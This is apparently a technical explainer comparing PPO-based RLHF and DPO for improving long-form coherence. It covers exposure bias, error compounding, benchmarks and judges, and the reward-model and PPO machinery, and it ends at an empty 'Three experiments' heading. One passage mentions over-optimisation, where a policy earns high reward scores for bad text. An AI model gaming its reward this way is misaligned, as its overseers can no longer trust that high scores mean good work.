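# PPO-based RLHF and direct preference optimisation as ways to make language models write coherent long text

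## How language models write, and what is compared here

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on judgements of whole answers. Developers apply them after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers piece by piece. The classic form of RLHF uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This form became the standard method after OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. DPO appeared in 2023 as a simpler substitute. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes DPO as dominant among open models by 2024.

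### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The sky is", it might give "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.1. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The user's request is called the prompt, and the model's full answer is called the completion.

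The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a completion y of n tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are tokens, such as "blue" with probability 0.6. The probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a completion with probability 0.36. For a thousand tokens at 0.9 each, the product is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Each token's probability also depends on all the text before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the text that every later token depends on.

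The software can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Sampling gives livelier prose, but the same prompt yields a different text each time. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each prompt five times and found that the length of the output varied widely. For one model built for long writing, the standard deviation of the length reached 103% of the mean. A benchmark that samples each prompt once cannot detect this variation.

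### From imitation to preferences

In SFT, developers show the model prompts with example completions, written by people or by other models, and adjust it to make those examples more probable. For an example completion e, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = −log π(e | x) = −Σₜ log π(eₜ | x, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss has no separate term for the text as a whole, so a word that decides whether chapter nine agrees with chapter one counts no more than an equally improbable comma. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *LongWriter-Zero* that this objective gives no explicit signal about global properties such as coherence. The model also trains on other writers' text but must later continue its own, a mismatch known as exposure bias.

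Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of two completions of the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer mentions light and the atmosphere only vaguely. The label applies to the whole completion, and the annotator does not have to identify the words that led to it.

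Both methods keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as SFT left it, and discourage the policy from straying far from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over completions y drawn from the policy

Suppose a prompt had only two possible completions, and the reference model assigned each a probability of 50%. A policy trained to assign them 90% and 10% would have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference model, compared with zero for an unchanged policy.

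In the PPO pipeline, developers first train a reward model, a network that gives a whole completion a single score, on the preference pairs. Training pushes the chosen completion's score above the rejected one's. The policy then writes new completions, and the reward model scores them. After subtracting a KL penalty weighted by a constant called beta, PPO shifts the policy in small steps towards text that scored well. DPO uses no separate reward model and no new completions. It adjusts the policy directly on the pairs, raising the chosen completion's probability against the rejected one's, with both measured relative to the reference model. Both methods have the same underlying objective, which is to maximise the reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model.

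The two pipelines also differ in where their text comes from. Offline training uses existing completions, such as a dataset of ranked answers that other models wrote. In online training, the model writes the completions while it learns. It answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and training updates the model before the next batch. PPO is online, while DPO in its original form is offline, though developers can also train on new pairs from the current model, a variant called online DPO. A test of PPO against ordinary DPO therefore changes both the algorithm and the source of the text.

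### What counts as long-form coherence

Long text has no fixed minimum length, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) sets the threshold at about 1,000 words for writing tasks and 500 for answers to questions. A long completion has long-form coherence if it keeps to its subject, does not contradict or repeat itself, and maintains its structure from start to end. Failures of coherence are easier to observe than coherence itself, and four recur in the literature: repetition, contradiction, topic drift and structural collapse.

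Models can also repeat ideas in different words. In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) had models write diaries covering a year and plan cities block by block. About 45% of the long outputs contained significant repetition, with entries for different dates and places describing the same events. In the same experiments, some models drifted when asked to design a skyscraper floor by floor. They described the first few floors correctly and then departed from the plan.

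*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest catalogue of contradictions, sorted into five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the invented world, factual details, and narrative style. In one machine-written story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file and then Robert Wilson on an identity card. Errors in factual detail and timeline were the most common, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length.

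Structural collapse means that a text loses its planned shape, for example by skipping sections or stopping early. When He and colleagues asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote seven on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, stopped after two, at about 176 words. A model judge still gave its stories 88.7% for quality. A text that short has little room to contradict itself, so a coherence score means little without the text's length.

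Later models do much better. On prompts that called for 8,000 to 10,000 words, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 9,000 words, and Li and colleagues found roughly one contradiction for every eleven of its stories. However, *ConWriter* (August 2026) still describes drifting consistency in the strong commercial models that people use for long writing.

### How researchers measure it

The most direct way to assess coherence is to have readers compare two completions of the same prompt and pick the better one. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Each vote reflects style, accuracy and length as well as coherence, so a higher win rate alone does not show that a system's texts are more coherent. Reading long texts is also slow and expensive. Simple formulas are faster and cheaper, but they detect few coherence problems. One common formula computes the share of word sequences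 that occur at least twice, so it misses a paragraph that repeats an earlier point in different words.

Most studies now use another language model as the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with experts on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, whereas earlier tests had mostly used answers of a few hundred tokens. Without a scoring guide, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 53% of pairs of creative texts, barely better than chance, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 64%. The judges differed even more on the structure of scientific surveys, where Qwen3-Max matched the expert ranking in 71% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 42%. Scoring guides and reference texts often improved agreement but sometimes reduced it.

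A high agreement rate can overstate a judge's reliability, because two raters agree on some items by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of short answers, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Some judges also favoured whichever answer they read first. The well-known bias of earlier judges towards longer answers had almost vanished, but that finding also comes from short texts.

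Reward models face the same difficulty during training. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) mostly had them pick the best of four long answers, and the top model scored 74.9% overall. Other language models supplied the correct labels for everything except mathematics, so much of that score reflects agreement with those models rather than with readers.

Benchmarks combine fixed prompts with a scoring rule, and three of them come up often in work on long writing. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongBench-Write, which has 120 prompts in Chinese and English, each with a required word count. The length score, which makes up half the total, is 100 for an exact match and falls to zero at four times the required length or a third of it. The other half is the average of six quality ratings by GPT-4o. One of these is for coherence, so coherence makes up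 a twelfth of the total. The coherence rating is only weakly sensitive to incoherence. It fell by only 6% when a model wrote each paragraph of a text separately from a shared outline, without seeing the others.

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 1,239 writing tasks across six domains, from law to advertising. A language model draws up five criteria for each task, and a smaller model trained as a critic scores the completion from 1 to 10 on each. The critic agreed with human annotators on 83% of comparisons. But coherence affects the score only when one of the five criteria covers it. The researchers also let models write up to 16,000 tokens but capped the critic's input at 2,048, so the critic cannot detect a contradiction between the opening of a long text and its last chapter.

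LongGenBench, the source of the diaries and skyscrapers, dispenses with general quality ratings and checks instructions at lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The prompt might require a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. The score records how many floors the model described and how many of these demands it met. That is a good test of whether a plan survives over a long stretch, but it says nothing about whether the content makes sense. Wu, Hee and colleagues themselves point to a San Francisco diary in which the weather stays warm into December. (An unrelated benchmark, *LongGenBench* (2024), has the same name. It puts many separate questions into one prompt and checks the answers in the single long response.)

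ConStory-Bench, by Li and colleagues, comes closest to measuring one part of coherence directly. A language model searches each story for contradictions, quotes the conflicting passages, and reports the number of contradictions per 10,000 words. A repetitive or shapeless story can still get a perfect score, and *ConWriter* adds that dividing by length makes a few errors count for less in a long story.

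### The question in two parts

The first part of the question is whether training on whole completions, by either method, fixes the failures that SFT leaves in long text. Answering this requires comparing an SFT model with the same model after preference training, and checking whether its text has become more coherent, not just longer or more pleasing.

The second part is whether PPO or DPO fixes the four failures better. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning generally gives better final performance, but calls the evidence mixed and is discussing language models in general. A clean test for long-form coherence would start both methods from the same SFT model, give them the same preference data, and score completions of several thousand words directly for the four failures.

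## What supervised fine-tuning leaves unresolved

A common criticism of SFT is that its loss covers one token at a time and so ignores the text as a whole. This misdescribes the loss, because the token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the entire completion. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, point out that minimising this loss over the training data is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model:

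KL(P ‖ π) = the average of log P(y | x) − log π(y | x) over completions y drawn from P

Here P is the distribution that the example completions come from. The divergence is zero only if the model gives every completion the same probability as P does. A model that fit P perfectly would therefore write text as coherent as the examples, with chapters that agree with one another as often as theirs do.

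Real models don't fit perfectly because data and network size are limited. This leaves SFT with three weaknesses: the model trains only on text that others began, the data contains no completions marked as bad, and the loss spreads probability over every kind of text in the data.

The prefix is the part of a completion that comes before the token being predicted. During SFT the prefix always comes from the training example, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose an example story has a dog named Rex, and at the dog's second appearance the model gives "Max" a higher probability than "Rex". Training adjusts the probabilities and continues with "Rex" in the text. If the model writes "Max" when generating alone, the name stays in the text, and every later token depends on a story with two names for one dog. Edited stories rarely contain this mistake, so the model has had little training in how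 to continue from it. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias.

The lack of bad examples matters because the SFT loss depends only on the probability of the example completion. Raising that probability lowers the combined probability of all other completions, but the loss is the same whichever ones become less likely. Suppose a model gives 40% to the example, 30% to a good paraphrase and 30% to a rambling version. Training could change these probabilities to 50%, 45% and 5%, or to 50%, 5% and 45%. The loss is 0.69 in both cases. A preference pair with the rambling version as the rejected completion would distinguish the two outcomes.

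SFT spreads probability because of the direction of the divergence it minimises. This divergence averages over the data, so it heavily penalises leaving out any kind of text found there and only lightly penalises adding text that is not. Suppose 90% of the examples are well organised and 10% ramble. A model that cuts rambling to 0.1% of its output has a divergence of 0.37 from the data. A model that keeps the nine-to-one ratio but puts 5% of its probability on gibberish has a divergence of only 0.05. The second model scores better under SFT, though most readers would choose the first. The KL penalty in PPO and DPO averages over the policy's own completions instead, so it is small when the policy drops a kind of text and large when the policy writes something to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

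### How errors can compound

Exposure bias is an old problem in imitation learning, where programs learn to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. This let them apply existing results about robots and games to language models.

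The central result is a bound on how fast mistakes can accumulate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss it in connection with programs that steer a kart and play Super Mario Bros. A program that copies a good driver has no recordings of a kart half off the track, because the driver never went there. Let ε be the program's error rate in situations that the expert encounters, and T the number of steps. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε. In the worst case that mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is wrong too, which adds up to T mistakes. Therefore

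expected extra mistakes ≤ T × Tε = T²ε

If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε. With an error rate ε of 0.1% and T = 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes, compared with 10 in the worst case. Doubling the length doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

Mistakes do accumulate this badly in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that Kääriäinen published in 2006, with an exact formula for the expected mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

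Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), trains the program on situations that it brings about itself:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels every situation the program reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The program trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

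With enough rounds, the bound becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get the kart back on the track within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the run, T. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, u is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

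Applying DAgger literally to language would require a person to supply the right next token after every faulty prefix. PPO replaces these corrections with a score for the whole completion. DPO exposes the model to its own mistakes only if developers sampled the preference pairs from the SFT model.

The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic for SFT, because it is based on a count of wrong actions, whereas SFT minimises a logarithmic loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed that loss for models that can represent the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one set of parameters serves every step, the error grows only in proportion to length. Training on the model's own behaviour cannot improve on that without further assumptions. Writers, however, do not always continue a text in the same way. For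 experts who vary, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can remain, but that it disappears if mistakes are recoverable, a condition similar to the one for DAgger. In their simplified language experiments, the quality of the imitation was largely independent of length. The damage exposure bias does to long text therefore depends on whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

### What happens after a slip

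Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a slip from which the text never recovers. The share of n-token texts with no slip is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% at 100 tokens but only 5% at 3,000. Reducing the chance to 0.01% raises the share at 3,000 tokens to 74%. Raising it to 90% would require the model to slip at most about once in 28,000 tokens.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, used this formula in 2023 to argue against models that write token by token. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

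H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99.9% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps without error. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of completing 6,931 steps, so a gain that looks negligible on a short test lets the model write text ten times as long at the same risk of error.

Both readings assume that the chance of an error stays constant and that the text never recovers from one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds the assumption of no recovery into its theory by using a measure of distance that later tokens can never reduce. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption of a constant error rate. Each new token depends on the earlier output, so errors are not independent, and there is evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a text.

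Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. The researchers then made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the conversation wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model became at turn 100, and greater size did not protect against this. With an error-free history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that turn, so length alone did them little harm.

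Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. In this thinking mode, they kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model less likely to continue whatever pattern the text contains. They also note that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened the influence of the old answers. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

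*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a similar pattern inside single long answers. Its tasks have exactly one correct output, such as the product of two matrices, so a program can check every item. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. That correlation could reflect harder problems, so the researchers also edited the models' partial answers. For this they used a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), because an early mistake there doesn't change the right answer for later letters. Inserting errors still made later errors more likely, and the harm from inserting errors was greater than the benefit from correcting them. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had appeared by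 about the 67th item.

In the worked example, these findings mean that the 5% of texts without a slip remain clean, but the other 95% can contain clusters of errors, because one slip makes the next more likely. A later sentence can repair an inconsistency in prose, for example by explaining why the dog has two names, but it can't make a wrong total in arithmetic right. Neither experiment measured how often models make such repairs in stories or reports.

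### Measuring exposure bias in prose

Researchers first noticed the problem in a cruder form. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) described how language models tend to produce bland, repetitive or incoherent text in open-ended writing. For example, Arora and colleagues gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the start of an encyclopedia passage about a naval blockade and had it always choose the most probable next token. It wrote a sentence in which the British and the Americans broke the blockade, then repeated that sentence over and over.

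To find out whether exposure bias was responsible, Arora and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue to a length of up to 512. A second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on those articles, stood in for the ideal writer. At each token they measured how far the model's probabilities departed from the ideal writer's, once after human prefixes and once after the model's own. Their main statistic is the excess error:

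excess error = (total error on the model's own text − total error on human text) / total error on human text

A value of zero would mean that the model does as well on its own text as on human text. But the total error on the model's own text grew almost as fast as the square of its length, close to the theoretical worst case. The researchers then compared ways of choosing tokens from the same model, including beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at once and picks the most probable at the end.

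| How the software chose tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Human text | n/a | 3% |

Decoding methods with less excess error generally produced less repetition, although beam search had more excess error and less repetition than greedy decoding. Arora and colleagues also describe the text sampled at temperature 1.2 as the most coherent, based on reading samples. In the sample they print, General Grant is under arrest at an invented "Battle of Camp Amish". Their measurements support a link between excess error and repetition much better than a link between excess error and coherence.

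They also found that perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's fit, does not capture the problem, because it is calculated using only human prefixes. Its correlation with the error per token was 0.9997 on human text but only 0.40 on the model's own text. Developers who choose an SFT model by its perplexity could therefore miss a tendency to deteriorate over a long completion.

Three years earlier, He and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a model on Wikipedia text and compared how well it continued real passages and passages it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the model should continue its own passages less well, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer. On automatic measures of quality and variety, the gap was about 1%. Human raters also scored the continuations from 0 to 5 on quality and on consistency with the preceding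 text. After 60-token prefixes, consistency averaged 3.93 for real prefixes and 3.80 for the model's own, a difference of about 3%, which was no larger than after 20-token prefixes.

When He et al. shuffled the words of a prefix, the text immediately after it was worse, but quality improved as the model wrote further. They suggest that this ability to recover offsets exposure bias and stops it from growing.

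Differences in method help explain the disagreement. He et al. used prefixes of at most about 100 tokens and had raters judge the next 20, while Arora et al. added up errors over as many as 512 tokens. Arora et al. also used a logarithmic measure with no upper limit, so a few extremely improbable tokens can add a great deal to the total. Their highest figures come from greedy decoding and beam search, which look for the most probable text instead of sampling from the distribution that training fits. But sampling from that distribution at temperature 1 still gave an excess error of 39%. Their ideal writer was a small language model, whose probabilities may mean little after a looping or garbled passage.

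Recent work still measures accumulated error. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of the excess-error statistic for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a distilled model that handles both images and text, the gap between error on reference text and error on the model's own text widens with length. Neither measures whether a long story contradicts itself. The older studies could not measure this either, because 512 tokens is too short for a contradiction between chapters. The evidence shows that models do worse on their own text under some conditions, but not how much of the incoherence in a 3,000-word text comes from exposure bias.

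### Training on whole completions

Researchers tried to reduce exposure bias with reinforcement learning before RLHF was applied to language models. In work first released in 2015, Ranzato and colleagues defined the problem and proposed training recurrent networks, the dominant design at the time, on whole sequences. The model generated its own text during training and received a reward for it, so it could learn to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them. Arora and colleagues write that this and similar methods improved results on various tasks, but that nobody had shown the improvement came from reducing exposure bias.

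Removing exposure bias does not help much if the training signal is poor. He and colleagues tested ScratchGAN, a model trained to produce text that a second network cannot distinguish from human writing. It did slightly better on its own prefixes than on real ones, so by their measure it had no exposure bias. Its developers nevertheless acknowledged that its text was worse than an ordinary model's.

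In a more recent experiment, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025, *RLSR*) kept the SFT data and changed only how the model learned from it. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and received a reward for each one based on its similarity to the human example. A separate network turned the answer and the example into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The reward was the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The model thus trained on its own text and received low scores for poor answers.

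Wang and colleagues tested three models on two datasets of 100,000 examples each. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The win rates are corrected for length, and the RLSR figures are for the smaller of two embedding networks.

| Model and dataset | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 4.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
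| Qwen 7B, TULU | 8.3% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 32B, TULU | 14.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

RLSR alone beat SFT in four of the six cases, and SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone in all six. SFT kept a large advantage over RLSR alone on IFEval, which checks explicit instructions such as a required word count. Llama scored 58% after SFT on TULU and 21% after RLSR alone, barely above the untrained model's 18%. An answer can be close in meaning to the example and still break the prompt's rules. SFT followed by RLSR raised the score to 63%.

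The experiment shows that SFT does not extract everything useful from its examples, at least for short answers. It says much less about long-form coherence. The RLSR models' answers averaged between roughly 900 and 2,300 characters, a few hundred words at most. The smaller embedding network also cut off its input after 512 tokens, so nothing beyond that point could affect the similarity score. Wang and colleagues added a separate penalty for long repeated passages as a precaution, although they report that training was stable without it. (*LongWriter-Zero* compares SFT with reinforcement learning on much longer texts.)

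RLHF may mainly help a model reach the standard of its SFT examples when it continues its own text, and seldom take it beyond them. Developers spend heavily on good examples for SFT, so a model that matched them reliably would already write well. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models offers some support. A model fine-tuned on Meta's own annotated examples earned reward model scores close to those of the RLHF versions.

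The main argument against this view is that people can judge work they could not produce. An annotator who cannot write a coherent 5,000-word story may still recognise which of two stories is more coherent, and preference labels pass that judgement on to the model. A model trained with RLHF could then write better than its examples, provided that the reward model captures the annotators' judgement accurately. Similar reward scores cannot settle whether it does, because a reward model may fail to detect the contradictions that separate a good long text from a mediocre one.

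This dispute affects the choice between PPO and DPO. If most of the gain comes from reducing exposure bias, PPO should clearly outperform DPO when the preference pairs come from other models, and the gap should shrink when they come from the model being trained. If the gain comes mainly from marking bad completions as bad, DPO should achieve most of it with either kind of pair. Later research has cast doubt on the idea that online training's advantage comes from models learning from their own mistakes.

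## Training with a reward model and PPO, 2019 to 2022

Before RLHF was applied to language, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. OpenAI then adapted the method to text in three papers that use the same basic pipeline. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to short story continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and produced better summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests and introduced InstructGPT.

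### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers sample several completions of each prompt, usually from the SFT model, and ask annotators to compare them. Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four completions and asked for the best one, because people had struggled to give consistent numerical scores in early experiments. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators compare pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine completions. A ranking of K completions contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four completions give six pairs and nine give 36.

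The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of a probability for every token. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of completion y for prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

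With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted preference for the first completion is 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring completion and 1.70 if they chose the other. For a choice among four completions, Ziegler and colleagues replaced σ with e^r(chosen) / Σ e^r, where the sum covers all four.

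These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their example answers. A completion that scores 2.0 then has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred to one that scores zero.

The formula places all completions for a prompt on one scale. If annotators like vivid prose and dislike contradictions, a vivid story with a contradiction can get the same score as a dull story without one. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other annotators 70%.

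### The KL-penalised objective

Next, the policy writes completions for a batch of prompts. The reward for each one is its score minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose a completion scores 2.0 and the log-ratio is 4, so the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to produce it. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 and the reward is 1.6. A completion that scores 1.7 and is equally likely under both models would get a higher reward.

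Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximise the average of this reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two completions are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference model gives them equal probability. At β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 82% and 18%. At β = 0.1, the first is more than three million times as likely as the second. The three papers used β values between 0.02 and 0.1 for their main summarisation and instruction models, but training stops well before the policy reaches this optimum.

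The penalty also depends on length, because a completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, while its score is a single number for the whole text. If each token contributes 0.01 on average, a 48-token summary has a log-ratio of 0.48 and, at β = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.05. A 5,000-token story has a penalty of 5.0, which would outweigh most differences in score. A value of β that suits short answers can therefore keep a long-form model very close to its starting point.

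The penalty is meant to keep the policy writing the kind of text that the reward model has learned to score. A policy that strays too far can earn high scores for bad text, a problem known as over-optimisation. The penalty also encourages variety by discouraging the policy from settling on a single answer. In the story task of Ziegler and colleagues, the annotators judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

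In that experiment, the text's coherence came from the reference model, and the penalty preserved it. Training can improve on the reference model's coherence only if the reward model gives higher scores to more coherent text. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work by Cho and colleagues, who trained a model of coherence on existing text and used it as the reward for long-form generation. OpenAI's papers used annotators' overall preferences instead.

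### Advantages and clipped updates

The reward model gives its score after the last token, but training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. PPO therefore uses a value network, which reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. Stiennon and colleagues initialised this network as a copy of the reward model, and got better results by keeping it separate from the policy than by having the two share parameters.

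Let sₜ be the prompt and all the tokens before token t, and V(sₜ) the value network's prediction. The reward for each token is its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the score:

Rₜ = −β log[π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

The value network shows how each token changed the outlook:

δₜ = Rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In the earlier example, a dog named Rex is later called Max. Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 1.2 just before the wrong name and 0.5 just after it. Ignoring the KL penalty, δ is −0.7 for "Max" and close to zero for the harmless words around it. The training signal falls on the mistake if the value network has learned that a changed name lowers the final score.

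Value networks make errors, so PPO does not rely on one prediction alone. It combines δ with the changes that follow, in a formula called generalised advantage estimation:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The advantage Âₜ estimates how much better the token turned out than expected. At λ = 0, it depends only on the immediate change in the value network's prediction. At λ = 1, it equals the total reward from that token onwards minus the network's prediction before it. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95.

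PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. It may update the policy several times on the same batch of completions, and by the second update the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. Large changes based on old text can be harmful, so PPO limits them. For each token, it maximises

min(fₜÂₜ, clip(fₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ), where fₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

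Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. With that value, if a token had a probability of 10% when it was generated, the objective stops increasing once its probability under the current policy rises above 12% for a positive advantage, or falls below 8% for a negative one. The value network trains alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The policy then generates a new batch and the process repeats.

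### Why long texts make credit assignment harder

Credit assignment means working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward. In a 48-token summary with λ at 0.95, an unexpectedly high or low score at the end reaches the first token with a weight of 9%. Over 100 tokens the weight is about 0.6%, and over 1,000 it is effectively zero. The opening of a long text can still receive credit, but only through the value network's predictions along the way. The network would have to predict the quality of the last chapter from the first.

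Setting λ to 1 lets the final score reach every token at full strength, but it makes the signal noisier. Suppose a text has n passages whose contributions to the score vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that one choice of plot lowers the score by 0.5. Without a value network, detecting that effect takes about n / 0.5² samples, which is 40 for 10 passages and 400 for 100. The 100-passage texts are also ten times as long, so the policy has to generate 100 times as many tokens to learn the same thing.

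SFT avoids this problem because it supplies a target for every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. A reward model's score can carry more information than a right-or-wrong result, but a long story still receives only one score.

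### Three experiments

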